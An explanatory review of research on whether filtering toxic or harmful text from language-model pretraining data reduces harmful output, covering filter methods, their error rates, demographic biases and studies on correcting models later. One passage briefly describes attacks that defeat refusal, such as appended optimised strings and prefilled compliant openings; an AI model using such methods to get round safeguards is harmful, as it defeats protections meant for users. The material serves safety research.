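# Does removing depictions of harm from training data make AI models less harmful?

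## What counts as removing depictions of harm, and what counts as a harmful disposition?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this from enormous collections of text, mostly copied from the public web. Some of that text is violent, hateful, obscene or criminal. Some developers delete such material before training begins, partly to make the model less inclined to cause harm. This practice is called pretraining data filtering, and researchers who have tested whether it achieves that aim have found mixed results. Psychologists had earlier asked a similar question about whether violent films, television and games make their audiences more aggressive.

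The argument for deletion is that a model trained on insults will imitate them, so the insults should be removed. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave this view early support. When five models wrote without a prompt, each could be expected to produce toxic text (rude, hateful or abusive language) within a hundred attempts. GPT-1, which was trained on a book collection with a high share of toxic passages, needed the fewest attempts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differed in size and design.

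The opposing argument is that a model needs examples of harm to tell it from anything else. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, defended keeping toxic text because it may help with tasks such as detecting hate speech, and because deleting it can erase some demographic groups from the data. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, also supposed that filtering would weaken a model's ability to detect bias. This argument and the opposing one can both be right, because they concern different abilities.

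### Pretraining, base models and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software splits the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens. The basic procedure doesn't mark passages as good or bad, so the model is trained to predict a threat in a forum post the same way it is trained to predict any other text.

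Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers teach it to do both in post-training, by training it further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that, for safety, the rejected answer can contain the harmful material and the preferred answer can contain a refusal. Filtering therefore changes the data the base model learns from, while the model learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples.

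Post-training alone leaves gaps. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it makes mistakes with both kinds of request. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a more fundamental reason to act earlier, which is that safety training only at the end may change a model's behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities largely the same.

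### How a filter works

A filter is a rule that software applies to each document before pretraining to decide whether to keep or delete it. The crudest kind checks only the web address and deletes pages from blacklisted sites. This can work against pornography, but Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toxicity of the Commons* that it does not directly address other offensive text.

Some filters delete every document that contains any word on a list. The best-documented case is C4, a large public collection of web pages from 2019, whose makers used a list of several hundred obscenities and slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares the collection with and without this filter. The filter removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion), presumably because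 a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, against 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

Word lists make such errors because they take no account of context. Arnett and colleagues found the word "bitch" many times in a set of historical newspapers, always referring to a dog or another animal. Lists also miss abuse that uses ordinary words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched the filtered C4 with a different word list and found toxic language in 0.01% of documents, while a classifier found it in 5.75%.

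Instead of a list, developers can use a classifier, a small model trained to reproduce people's ratings of texts and then run over new documents. Much of the research uses Perspective API, a service built to score online comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, so a text scoring 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as not. Because the service limits how many requests a user may send, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained to imitate Perspective's scores across billions of documents. Such a classifier will tend to reproduce Perspective's mistakes.

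Filtering by score requires choosing a threshold above which documents are removed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested five thresholds on a version of C4 without the word-list step. A threshold of 0.95 kept 98% of the data, 0.9 kept 95%, 0.7 kept 86%, 0.5 kept 76% and 0.3 kept 61%. Other teams found far less text in the upper half of the scale. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of one web collection and 4.3% of another scored 0.5 or higher. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that 4.14% of a mixed collection of 339 billion tokens scored above 0.5 and 73.6% scored below 0.2.

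The same service at the same threshold flags 4% of one collection and 24% of another. Differences between the collections may explain part of this gap, and the length of the text scored at once may explain more. Prabhumoye and colleagues cut documents into samples of 2,000 tokens before scoring, and warn that averaging the scores of smaller chunks does not give an accurate score for a long document. Readers therefore learn little from a threshold unless the developer also reports how much text it removed.

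Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text. Engineers track these two errors with recall, the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and precision, the share of caught documents that are harmful. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) ran Perspective API on 491 web pages that two specialists had labelled. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.51, so it missed about half of the harmful pages. Harmful pages were much more common in the test set than on the web at large, where precision would probably be lower. Some developers accept losing more harmless text to catch more harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the team used the higher of two classifiers' scores for each document to maximise recall, though they named the loss of informative text as a major difficulty.

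Two filters with the same purpose may also delete different things. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that one common classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged as harmful. It also surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to harmful training text, though recent developers tended to disclose little about the one they used. Filters differ partly because they target different things. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training collection, acknowledges that toxicity has no single definition.

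### Depicting harm, endorsing it and giving instructions for it

A newspaper account of a stabbing depicts harm. A post that praises the attacker and hopes for more endorses it. A page that explains how to poison someone without detection gives instructions for causing it. A terrorist's manifesto often does all three, but a model plausibly learns different things from each. Endorsement gives it an attitude to imitate, instructions give it a capability, and many depictions help it understand what harm is and how people respond to it.

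Toxicity scores measure rudeness, so they do not track these distinctions. Polite instructions for poisoning someone can score lower than a novel whose characters insult each other. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that 18% of samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of unpublished books, had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with 0.1% of samples from a collection of health-research documents. A strict toxicity filter will therefore delete a lot of fiction, regardless of its attitude to the violence it depicts.

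Mendu and colleagues designed a scheme with three labels to improve on this. Safe covers pages unrelated to any listed harm. Topical covers pages that discuss a harm neutrally or to educate, such as an encyclopaedia's history of riots or a guide to recovery from addiction. Toxic covers pages that promote a harm or help someone commit it, such as racist propaganda or instructions for buying drugs on hidden markets. The scheme separates most depictions of harm from endorsement and instruction, but it puts those two under one label.

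The team used GPT-4 Omni to label a million pages from each of three web collections. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages were Toxic, and between 3.4% and 10.6% were Topical. The imbalance was much greater for hate and violence. In C4, 2.8% of pages were Topical and 0.3% Toxic in that category, so a filter that deleted everything on the subject would discard about nine neutral pages for each harmful one. C4's word list seems to have done little to remove hate and violence, since the Toxic share was no lower than the 0.2% in Common Crawl, the raw web archive from which C4 comes. For sexual content, however, the Toxic share was 0.5% in C4 and 2.2% in Common Crawl.

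Even HarmFormer, the classifier the team trained on this scheme, is unreliable on hate and violence. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88 on Toxic sexual content, but only 0.59 and 0.44 on hate and violence. Most of its false positives across all categories were pages that reported an incident without approving of it. Arnett and colleagues had the same difficulty with a scale that runs from 0, for text that mentions violence or stereotypes objectively, to 3, for text that calls for violence or promotes hatred. The language models they tried as raters reacted strongly to any description of violent events. In practice, "removing depictions of harm" usually means removing whatever a particular classifier flagged, which is some mixture of the three kinds of text.

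### What a harmful disposition is, and how experiments test for one

A harmful disposition is a tendency to produce harmful text or choose harmful actions across many situations. It differs from knowledge, which is having the facts or skills that a harmful act requires, and from recognition, which is the ability to tell harmful text or requests from harmless ones. A toxicologist, for example, knows how poisons work and can recognise a poisoning but has no inclination to poison anyone. Filtering training data might reduce any one of the three in a model without reducing the others.

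Experiments do not observe dispositions directly. They measure behaviour in particular settings, and four measurements recur in the research.

The oldest measure of a harmful disposition is the base model's harmful output. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model continue every opening 25 times with up to 20 tokens, and scored the results with Perspective API. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the non-toxic ones. This is narrow evidence of a disposition, because a base model that continues an abusive sentence abusively is predicting its text accurately, and a rude continuation of 20 tokens reveals little about whether the model would give harmful advice or act harmfully. Also, when researchers use Perspective API both to filter the training data and to grade the model, abuse that it fails to detect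 is missed at both steps. The team's own judgements of machine-written text agreed with Perspective API's 80% of the time.

Researchers measure recognition by asking a model to sort harmful text from harmless text. Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and stereotypes before testing it, so their test measures how well pretraining prepared the model to learn the task. Prabhumoye and colleagues instead put 32 labelled examples in the prompt and did no further training.

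Refusal after post-training is closer to what users of a finished assistant encounter. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Plain requests no longer distinguish methods well, because all three small models that Li and colleagues trained or borrowed had attack success rates near zero on such requests. The models differed under attack, for instance when the attacker appended a string of characters optimised to defeat refusal, or wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and left the model to continue.

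Durability is how well refusal survives further training. Customers often adapt a model to their own purposes, and as Li and colleagues note, even harmless training examples can weaken its safeguards. A method that looks good at release may therefore look worse after further training.

A single intervention can improve one of these measurements while worsening another. An abusive post gives the model both something to copy and an example of what abuse looks like, so deleting such posts can reduce both toxic output and the model's ability to recognize toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues found. Recognizing harm also doesn't guarantee refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model may internally represent a request as harmful while giving the harmful answer.

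Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to study such conflicts in a controlled setting. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as a legitimate warning. The reverse, naming a drug that causes heart failure when given the condition, counted as help for a poisoner. When the team deleted only the second kind, the trained model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of prompts if an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, and to 43.2% after further training on harmless data. It could evidently infer the deleted information from the warnings. When the team deleted the warnings as well, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model had only 135 million parameters, and real instructions are seldom reversed warnings, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary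 web text. But the experiment shows that a model can acquire a harmful capability from text that no sensible filter would flag as harmful.

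## Do models trained on filtered text write less harmful text, and can they still recognise it?

Filtering toxic text before pretraining makes a model less likely to write such text and slightly worse at recognising it. The main evidence comes from three experiments published between 2020 and 2023. All three relied on Perspective API, so they measured abusive language rather than dangerous advice or harmful actions.

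### How much toxic output falls

In the earliest of these experiments, Gehman and colleagues took the finished GPT-2 and continued its pretraining on non-toxic web documents, rather than filtering its pretraining text from the start. After this extra training, 59% of toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, down from 88%. For non-toxic openings, the share fell from 48% to 23%. Extra training on toxic documents raised the shares to 96% and 77%. When the team instead blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of obscenities and slurs, 81% of toxic openings still led to toxic text.

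Some toxicity may have survived because GPT-2 had already learned it from its original training text, which included at least 63,000 documents shared in forums that Reddit banned or quarantined. The team wondered whether a model can ever fully forget such material. They also found 327 openings that drew a very toxic continuation from every model they tested, including the detoxified ones. Some were harmless in themselves but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

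In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind removed toxic text before pretraining. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on C4, then trained the same design on three filtered versions of C4. The filters used very strict thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on Perspective API's scale, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The table gives the share of cases in which Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

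| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Unfiltered C4, with output screening | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Threshold 0.05, with output screening | 1% | 1% | 8% |

For toxic prompts, the mildest filter achieved about half of the total reduction while deleting only 15% of the documents. Output screening worked better than even the strictest filter. It generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as safe, or the least toxic if none passed. A developer who only wants to keep abuse away from users can therefore do more by screening the output than by deleting most of the training text. But screening doesn't change the model's tendency to write toxic text, and anyone who can run the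 model without the screen can avoid it. Combining the two methods gave the lowest rates of toxic output.

A prompt counts as a failure if any one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so the failure rate can stay high even when toxic continuations have become rare. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, a failure rate of 87% would mean that about 8 in 100 continuations were toxic, and a rate of 41% would mean about 2 in 100. On that rough assumption, the strictest filter reduced toxic continuations by nearly three quarters.

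The non-toxic prompts are also less ordinary than they sound, because many are the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues built the benchmark by taking equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity and cutting each sentence in half. Typical users would presumably see toxic output less often than the 44% in the table implies.

### Why toxic prompts still work after filtering

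For a base model, an abusive prompt is strong evidence that more abuse will follow, so even a small amount of abusive text left in the training data can strongly influence what the model writes.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that toxic sources make up 4% of the training text, and that a toxic prompt is 100 times likelier to come from a toxic source than from a harmless one. Suppose also that toxic sources always continue with toxic text and harmless sources never do. A model that predicts this text accurately will write a toxic continuation as often as such a prompt comes from a toxic source:

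- Before filtering, toxic sources have a weight of 0.04 × 100 = 4, and harmless sources have a weight of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. The chance of a toxic continuation is 4 ÷ 4.96, or about 81%.
- A filter then catches 90% of the toxic text and deletes nothing else. The weight of toxic sources falls to 0.004 × 100 = 0.4, while the weight of harmless sources stays at 0.96. The chance is now 0.4 ÷ 1.36, or about 29%.

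Deleting nine tenths of the toxic text has cut the risk by less than two thirds. To bring the risk below 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.8% of the toxic text. Real filters catch far less. Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective API caught 51% of harmful pages. If this filter caught the same share of toxic text, the risk would fall only to about 67%.

For a neutral prompt, which is equally likely to come from either kind of source, the same arithmetic gives a roughly tenfold fall in the chance, from 4% to 0.4%. The illustration therefore implies that filtering should help much more with neutral prompts than with toxic ones, but the experiments do not clearly show this. Welbl and colleagues also averaged the worst toxicity score for each prompt. With the strictest filter, this average fell by a similar proportion for both kinds of prompt, from 0.72 to 0.47 for toxic ones and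 from 0.47 to 0.33 for non-toxic ones. One reason may be that the benchmark's non-toxic prompts are unusual. Another may be that real text does not divide neatly into toxic and harmless sources. A long and mostly harmless document may quote abuse, and a filter that scores whole documents will often keep it.

### Whether people agree with the automatic scores

Welbl and colleagues had used Perspective API both to filter the text and to grade the models, so they also asked people to judge 300 continuations from each model. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. The raters also found less toxicity in the detoxified models' output, and their average ratings mostly put the models in the same order as the automatic scores. Agreement among the raters was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

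The automatic scores became less trustworthy as the models improved. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective API had scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This is expected of an imperfect classifier, because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real cases become rare. Many of the false alarms mentioned particular groups of people. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower the score might therefore end up suppressing references to gay people instead of abuse.

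In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text, replacing every document flagged by a classifier called Detoxify. In one of the largest models, filtering lowered the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 59% to 36% when Detoxify also did the grading. The share fell less, from 56% to 41%, when graded by a second classifier, which was designed to detect veiled abuse such as stereotypes and had played no part in the filtering. Filtering evidently reduces toxicity by more than one definition, but a grader that misses the same kinds of toxicity as the filter will probably exaggerate the benefit.

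### The trade-off between writing and recognising toxic text

Longpre and colleagues tested how much harmful text models wrote and how well the same models recognised it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two collections, C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, web pages, research papers and computer code. For each collection, they trained one model on everything, five on text filtered at different Perspective API thresholds, and one on text filtered with C4's word list. They also tried an inverse filter on C4, removing the least toxic documents.

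To measure toxic output, the team used the toxic and non-toxic openings from Gehman and colleagues, plus a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. They tested recognition after further training on labelled examples, using three collections of offensive text. The score was the percentage chance that the model would rate a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

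The table shows the results for C4. Output and recognition figures are average percentage changes from the unfiltered model, and question-answering figures are changes in average score.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7 |
| No filter | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0 | −0.7% | +0.2 |
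| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |

The most heavily filtered model wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising toxicity. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at recognising it on every test, but wrote the most toxic text. Models trained on the Pile showed the same trade-off with smaller changes. Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 reduced toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%. With that filter, 79% of toxic openings still led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 89% without a filter.

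The word list was less efficient than the classifier. On C4 it reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as the classifier's 0.7 threshold, but kept only 79% of the data instead of 86%. It also reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text slightly more.

A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Recognition fell sharply only at the strictest threshold, and mostly on one kind of material. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of a hate speech collection designed to defeat classifiers, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a collection of offensive social stereotypes. The heavily filtered model could still learn to identify familiar kinds of offence, but it had more trouble with deliberately difficult cases, which matter more to a website's moderators.

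Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from these small differences. The team trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive. They also report two sets of recognition scores for models trained on all of C4, and the two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. Their averages are almost identical, so the pattern across all the tests is more reliable than any one result.

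The other limitation is that the extra training before the recognition test could make up for some of what the filter had removed, so the test may understate the loss. Welbl and colleagues came closer to measuring what pretraining alone had taught by training a simple classifier on their model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter. They called this a modest drop, although their filter had deleted 78% of the documents.

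### Missing toxicity or missing text?

Filtering also shrinks the training data, which could weaken a model regardless of what the deleted documents contained. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss question answering. At the strictest threshold, the average score across a wide range of question sets fell by 2.7 points. The largest drop, 4.4 points, was on questions based on web pages, although most of them had nothing to do with toxicity. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data probably trained on more repetitive, less varied text.

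Other results from the same study suggest that losing text isn't the whole explanation. Question answering improved by 1.7 points when the inverse filter deleted 8% of C4, but fell by 0.7 points when the 0.9 threshold deleted only 5%. The team also tested a quality filter, which keeps documents that resemble books and encyclopaedia articles. Its strictest setting deleted more than half of C4, but recognition improved by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7 points. Since losing text does not by itself damage recognition, the more likely cause is the loss of toxic examples, or of whatever usually accompanies them.

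Toxic documents are often valuable in other ways. In C4 they were about 2.5 times as long as the average document and scored higher for quality than documents with little toxicity. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose as well as swearing, sex and cruelty. Leaving books out of the Pile removed 7% of the data and lowered toxic output by 6.2%, recognition of toxic text by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7 points. Leaving out Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, raised toxic output by 4.2%. A model's toxicity evidently depends on the whole mix of its training text, including how much of it is harmless.

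Coalson and colleagues replaced filtered documents with clean ones, which removed much of the problem of having less text to train on. The model described above was no worse at predicting ordinary, non-toxic web text, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell only from 50.9% to 49.1%. When Welbl and colleagues deleted 78% of C4 without replacing it, accuracy on the same kind of test fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and their model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Much of the general damage from very strict filtering therefore seems to come from having too little text, which a developer with a large supply of clean documents could avoid. Coalson and colleagues did not test whether their model could still recognise harmful text, so their experiment cannot show whether replacement documents would preserve that ability.

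Their own method kept the toxic text in the training data. They selected the 2% of tokens that they estimated contributed most to toxic output, and trained the model to make those tokens less probable. Only 6.5% of prompts then led to toxic text, compared with 36% after filtering, though the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Whether training on toxic text produces a toxic model therefore depends on what the training procedure rewards the model for doing with that text.

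Another alternative is to clean up the wording of the training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced toxicity with a negligible effect on other tasks. It also warns that heavy cleaning can make a model's writing more uniform and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity.

### Who is deleted along with the harm

Average scores can hide losses that fall mainly on particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that common detoxification techniques made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the problem to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. If a minority group's name often appears in abusive examples, a classifier can treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

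Welbl and colleagues found the same problem when they filtered the training text. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more for women. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group tested, but filtering worsened those predictions most. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

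These losses concern how well the model handles text by and about each group, not whether it insults them. When the team used tweets as prompts, automatic scores suggested that the filtered model still responded more toxically to African American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects. The raters judged only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a modest difference.

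To measure what filters delete, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified about 128,000 mentions of known people in each of five samples from Common Crawl and matched the names to a database of gender and origin. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Among people from minorities or formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of the mentions of men. A classifier used for the Dolma collection removed much less overall, but it deleted mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men (0.9% against 0.3%).

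Part of this imbalance is intentional. Among Western women, the filters removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation, though it was not one of the five most common occupations for Western women in the samples. A developer who wants to exclude pornography will accept that result. But the model still learns about women from text that has been filtered more heavily than the text about men.

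Quality filters had the opposite bias. One removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. However, it would be a poor substitute for a toxicity filter, because it kept 69.3% of the sentences that the other methods had marked as harmful.

A 2026 follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues), extended the work to transgender people, examining sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The set contains only flagged sentences, so these percentages don't show how much of all writing about transgender people the list would remove. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about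 people who are not transgender, which suggests that the disparity depends on the words in the list.

The team also asked two linguistics students whether they would delete particular sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the material that the filters had flagged, including a sentence from a film review that described one character as a "baby dyke" and compared another to the activist Sylvia Rivera. This figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Two students also cannot represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

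Some developers have responded to these drawbacks by leaving toxic text in the training data, as Meta did with Llama 2. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 identified toxic text without removing it and used that information at a later stage. Longpre and colleagues similarly recommend that developers preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and reduce its toxic output afterwards. That plan works only if later training can correct a model trained on toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites two experiments in which harmful training data sometimes led to safer models, which suggests that keeping such text may even help.

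## Is a model that has seen toxic text easier to correct afterwards?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining makes later correction work better. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Models trained on this text at first wrote more toxic text than a model trained without it, but they wrote less after correction. The advantage was large with some correction methods and slight with others. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

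### Why a rare concept might be hard to remove

The activations a model computes while processing text form a point in a space with many dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, one direction might represent how abusive a passage is, and another whether it concerns medicine. Models have more concepts to represent than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

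Overlap between concepts makes it hard to change one without affecting others. If abuse and medicine have similar directions, pushing the activations away from abuse also pushes them away from medicine, and the model gets worse at writing about illness. Li, Chen and colleagues hypothesised that concepts which seldom appear in the training text overlap most with others. If they are right, a filter that makes abuse rare in the training text also makes abuse harder to suppress without side effects.

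They measured the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and its entanglement is the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other feature j. Because the vectors have length 1, vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a direction along the same line as another. They use the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones.

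For example, if three features are evenly spaced in a plane, each has an entanglement of 0.5, and a push of 10 units along one direction shifts the activations by 5 units along each of the others. If instead two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is perpendicular to the line midway between them, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

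The team tested the hypothesis on a model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences, so the model had twelve features to represent. When twelve features share four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The features from well-represented sources averaged about 0.8. When the team made one source rare, its features were more entangled than that. As they added more of its data, the entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average. The result supports the claim that rarity increases overlap, though a four-dimensional model is much simpler than a language model.

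*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support from real models. The more often the training text mentioned the two halves of a fact together, such as France and Paris for the capital of France, the more likely the model was to represent that kind of fact in a simple linear way. This evidence is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than toxicity.

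### The experiment with 4chan

For the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added 4chan posts in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5%. They trained two models on each mixture, and the mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. One classifier had found toxic language in almost 6% of C4's documents, so the experiment compares models that saw a little toxic text with models that saw much more.

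The team measured how well each model represented toxicity using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the model must hold that information in an accessible form. The team trained one probe for every attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, using 8,960 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. The statements came from the ToxiGen dataset, and people had rated them for toxicity. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters more because the team's main correction method uses only the best heads.

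This evidence is weaker than the hypothesis requires. The team did not measure entanglement in the language models, where nobody knows how many features there are. They measured probe accuracy instead, but a probe can detect a concept accurately even if the concept overlaps with others. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and judged about 11 to be toxic for the model trained with 4chan text and about 6 for the model trained without it. The first list includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the second includes "Gay", so the probes may have partly detected the names of groups that people often insult.

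The main correction method was steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text, by an amount the user sets. The team also tried prompting for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and direct preference optimisation, or DPO (training the model to favour the better of two answers). They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better for both toxicity and loss.

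| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
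| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but ended up less toxic with every method. The best support for the hypothesis comes from weak steering, which raised the loss by only 0.03 in both models but lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the model with 4chan text and by 5 points in the model without. DPO also worked much better on the model with 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed by only 1.7 points on ToxiGen, which could easily be noise with two training runs per mixture.

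Adding toxic text to the training data helped only up to a point. With steering, output toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. The pattern was similar with DPO, where the ToxiGen score rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%. The best proportion probably depends on the model and the data, and the researchers advise developers to find it by experiment.

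### How far to trust the result

Strong steering produces the most striking scores but also does the most damage. It raised the loss of the model with 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 14 equally likely tokens and choosing among 25. The loss of the model without 4chan text rose by less than half as much. Under the entanglement argument, the model with 4chan text should have been damaged less, because steering against a cleaner direction should be safer. But the same setting may shift one model's activations further than the other's, so it is fairer to compare how much each model's toxicity fell for a given rise in loss. By that measure, strong steering was equally efficient in both models.

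The model trained with 4chan text was about as fluent under medium steering (loss 2.85) as the model trained without it was under strong steering (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on statements from ToxiGen, which may partly explain why the 4chan model did so much better on that benchmark. The benefit of toxic data looks reliable when steering is light, but doubtful when it is strong.

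Most developers also don't use steering to correct models. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison called AxBench, in which steering performed poorly against simple prompting and fine-tuning. The DPO result is therefore more relevant to practice, but the team used UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked answers that mainly rewards helpfulness. Training on it barely improved the model that had seen no 4chan text. A preference set aimed at toxicity might have improved that model more and narrowed the gap.

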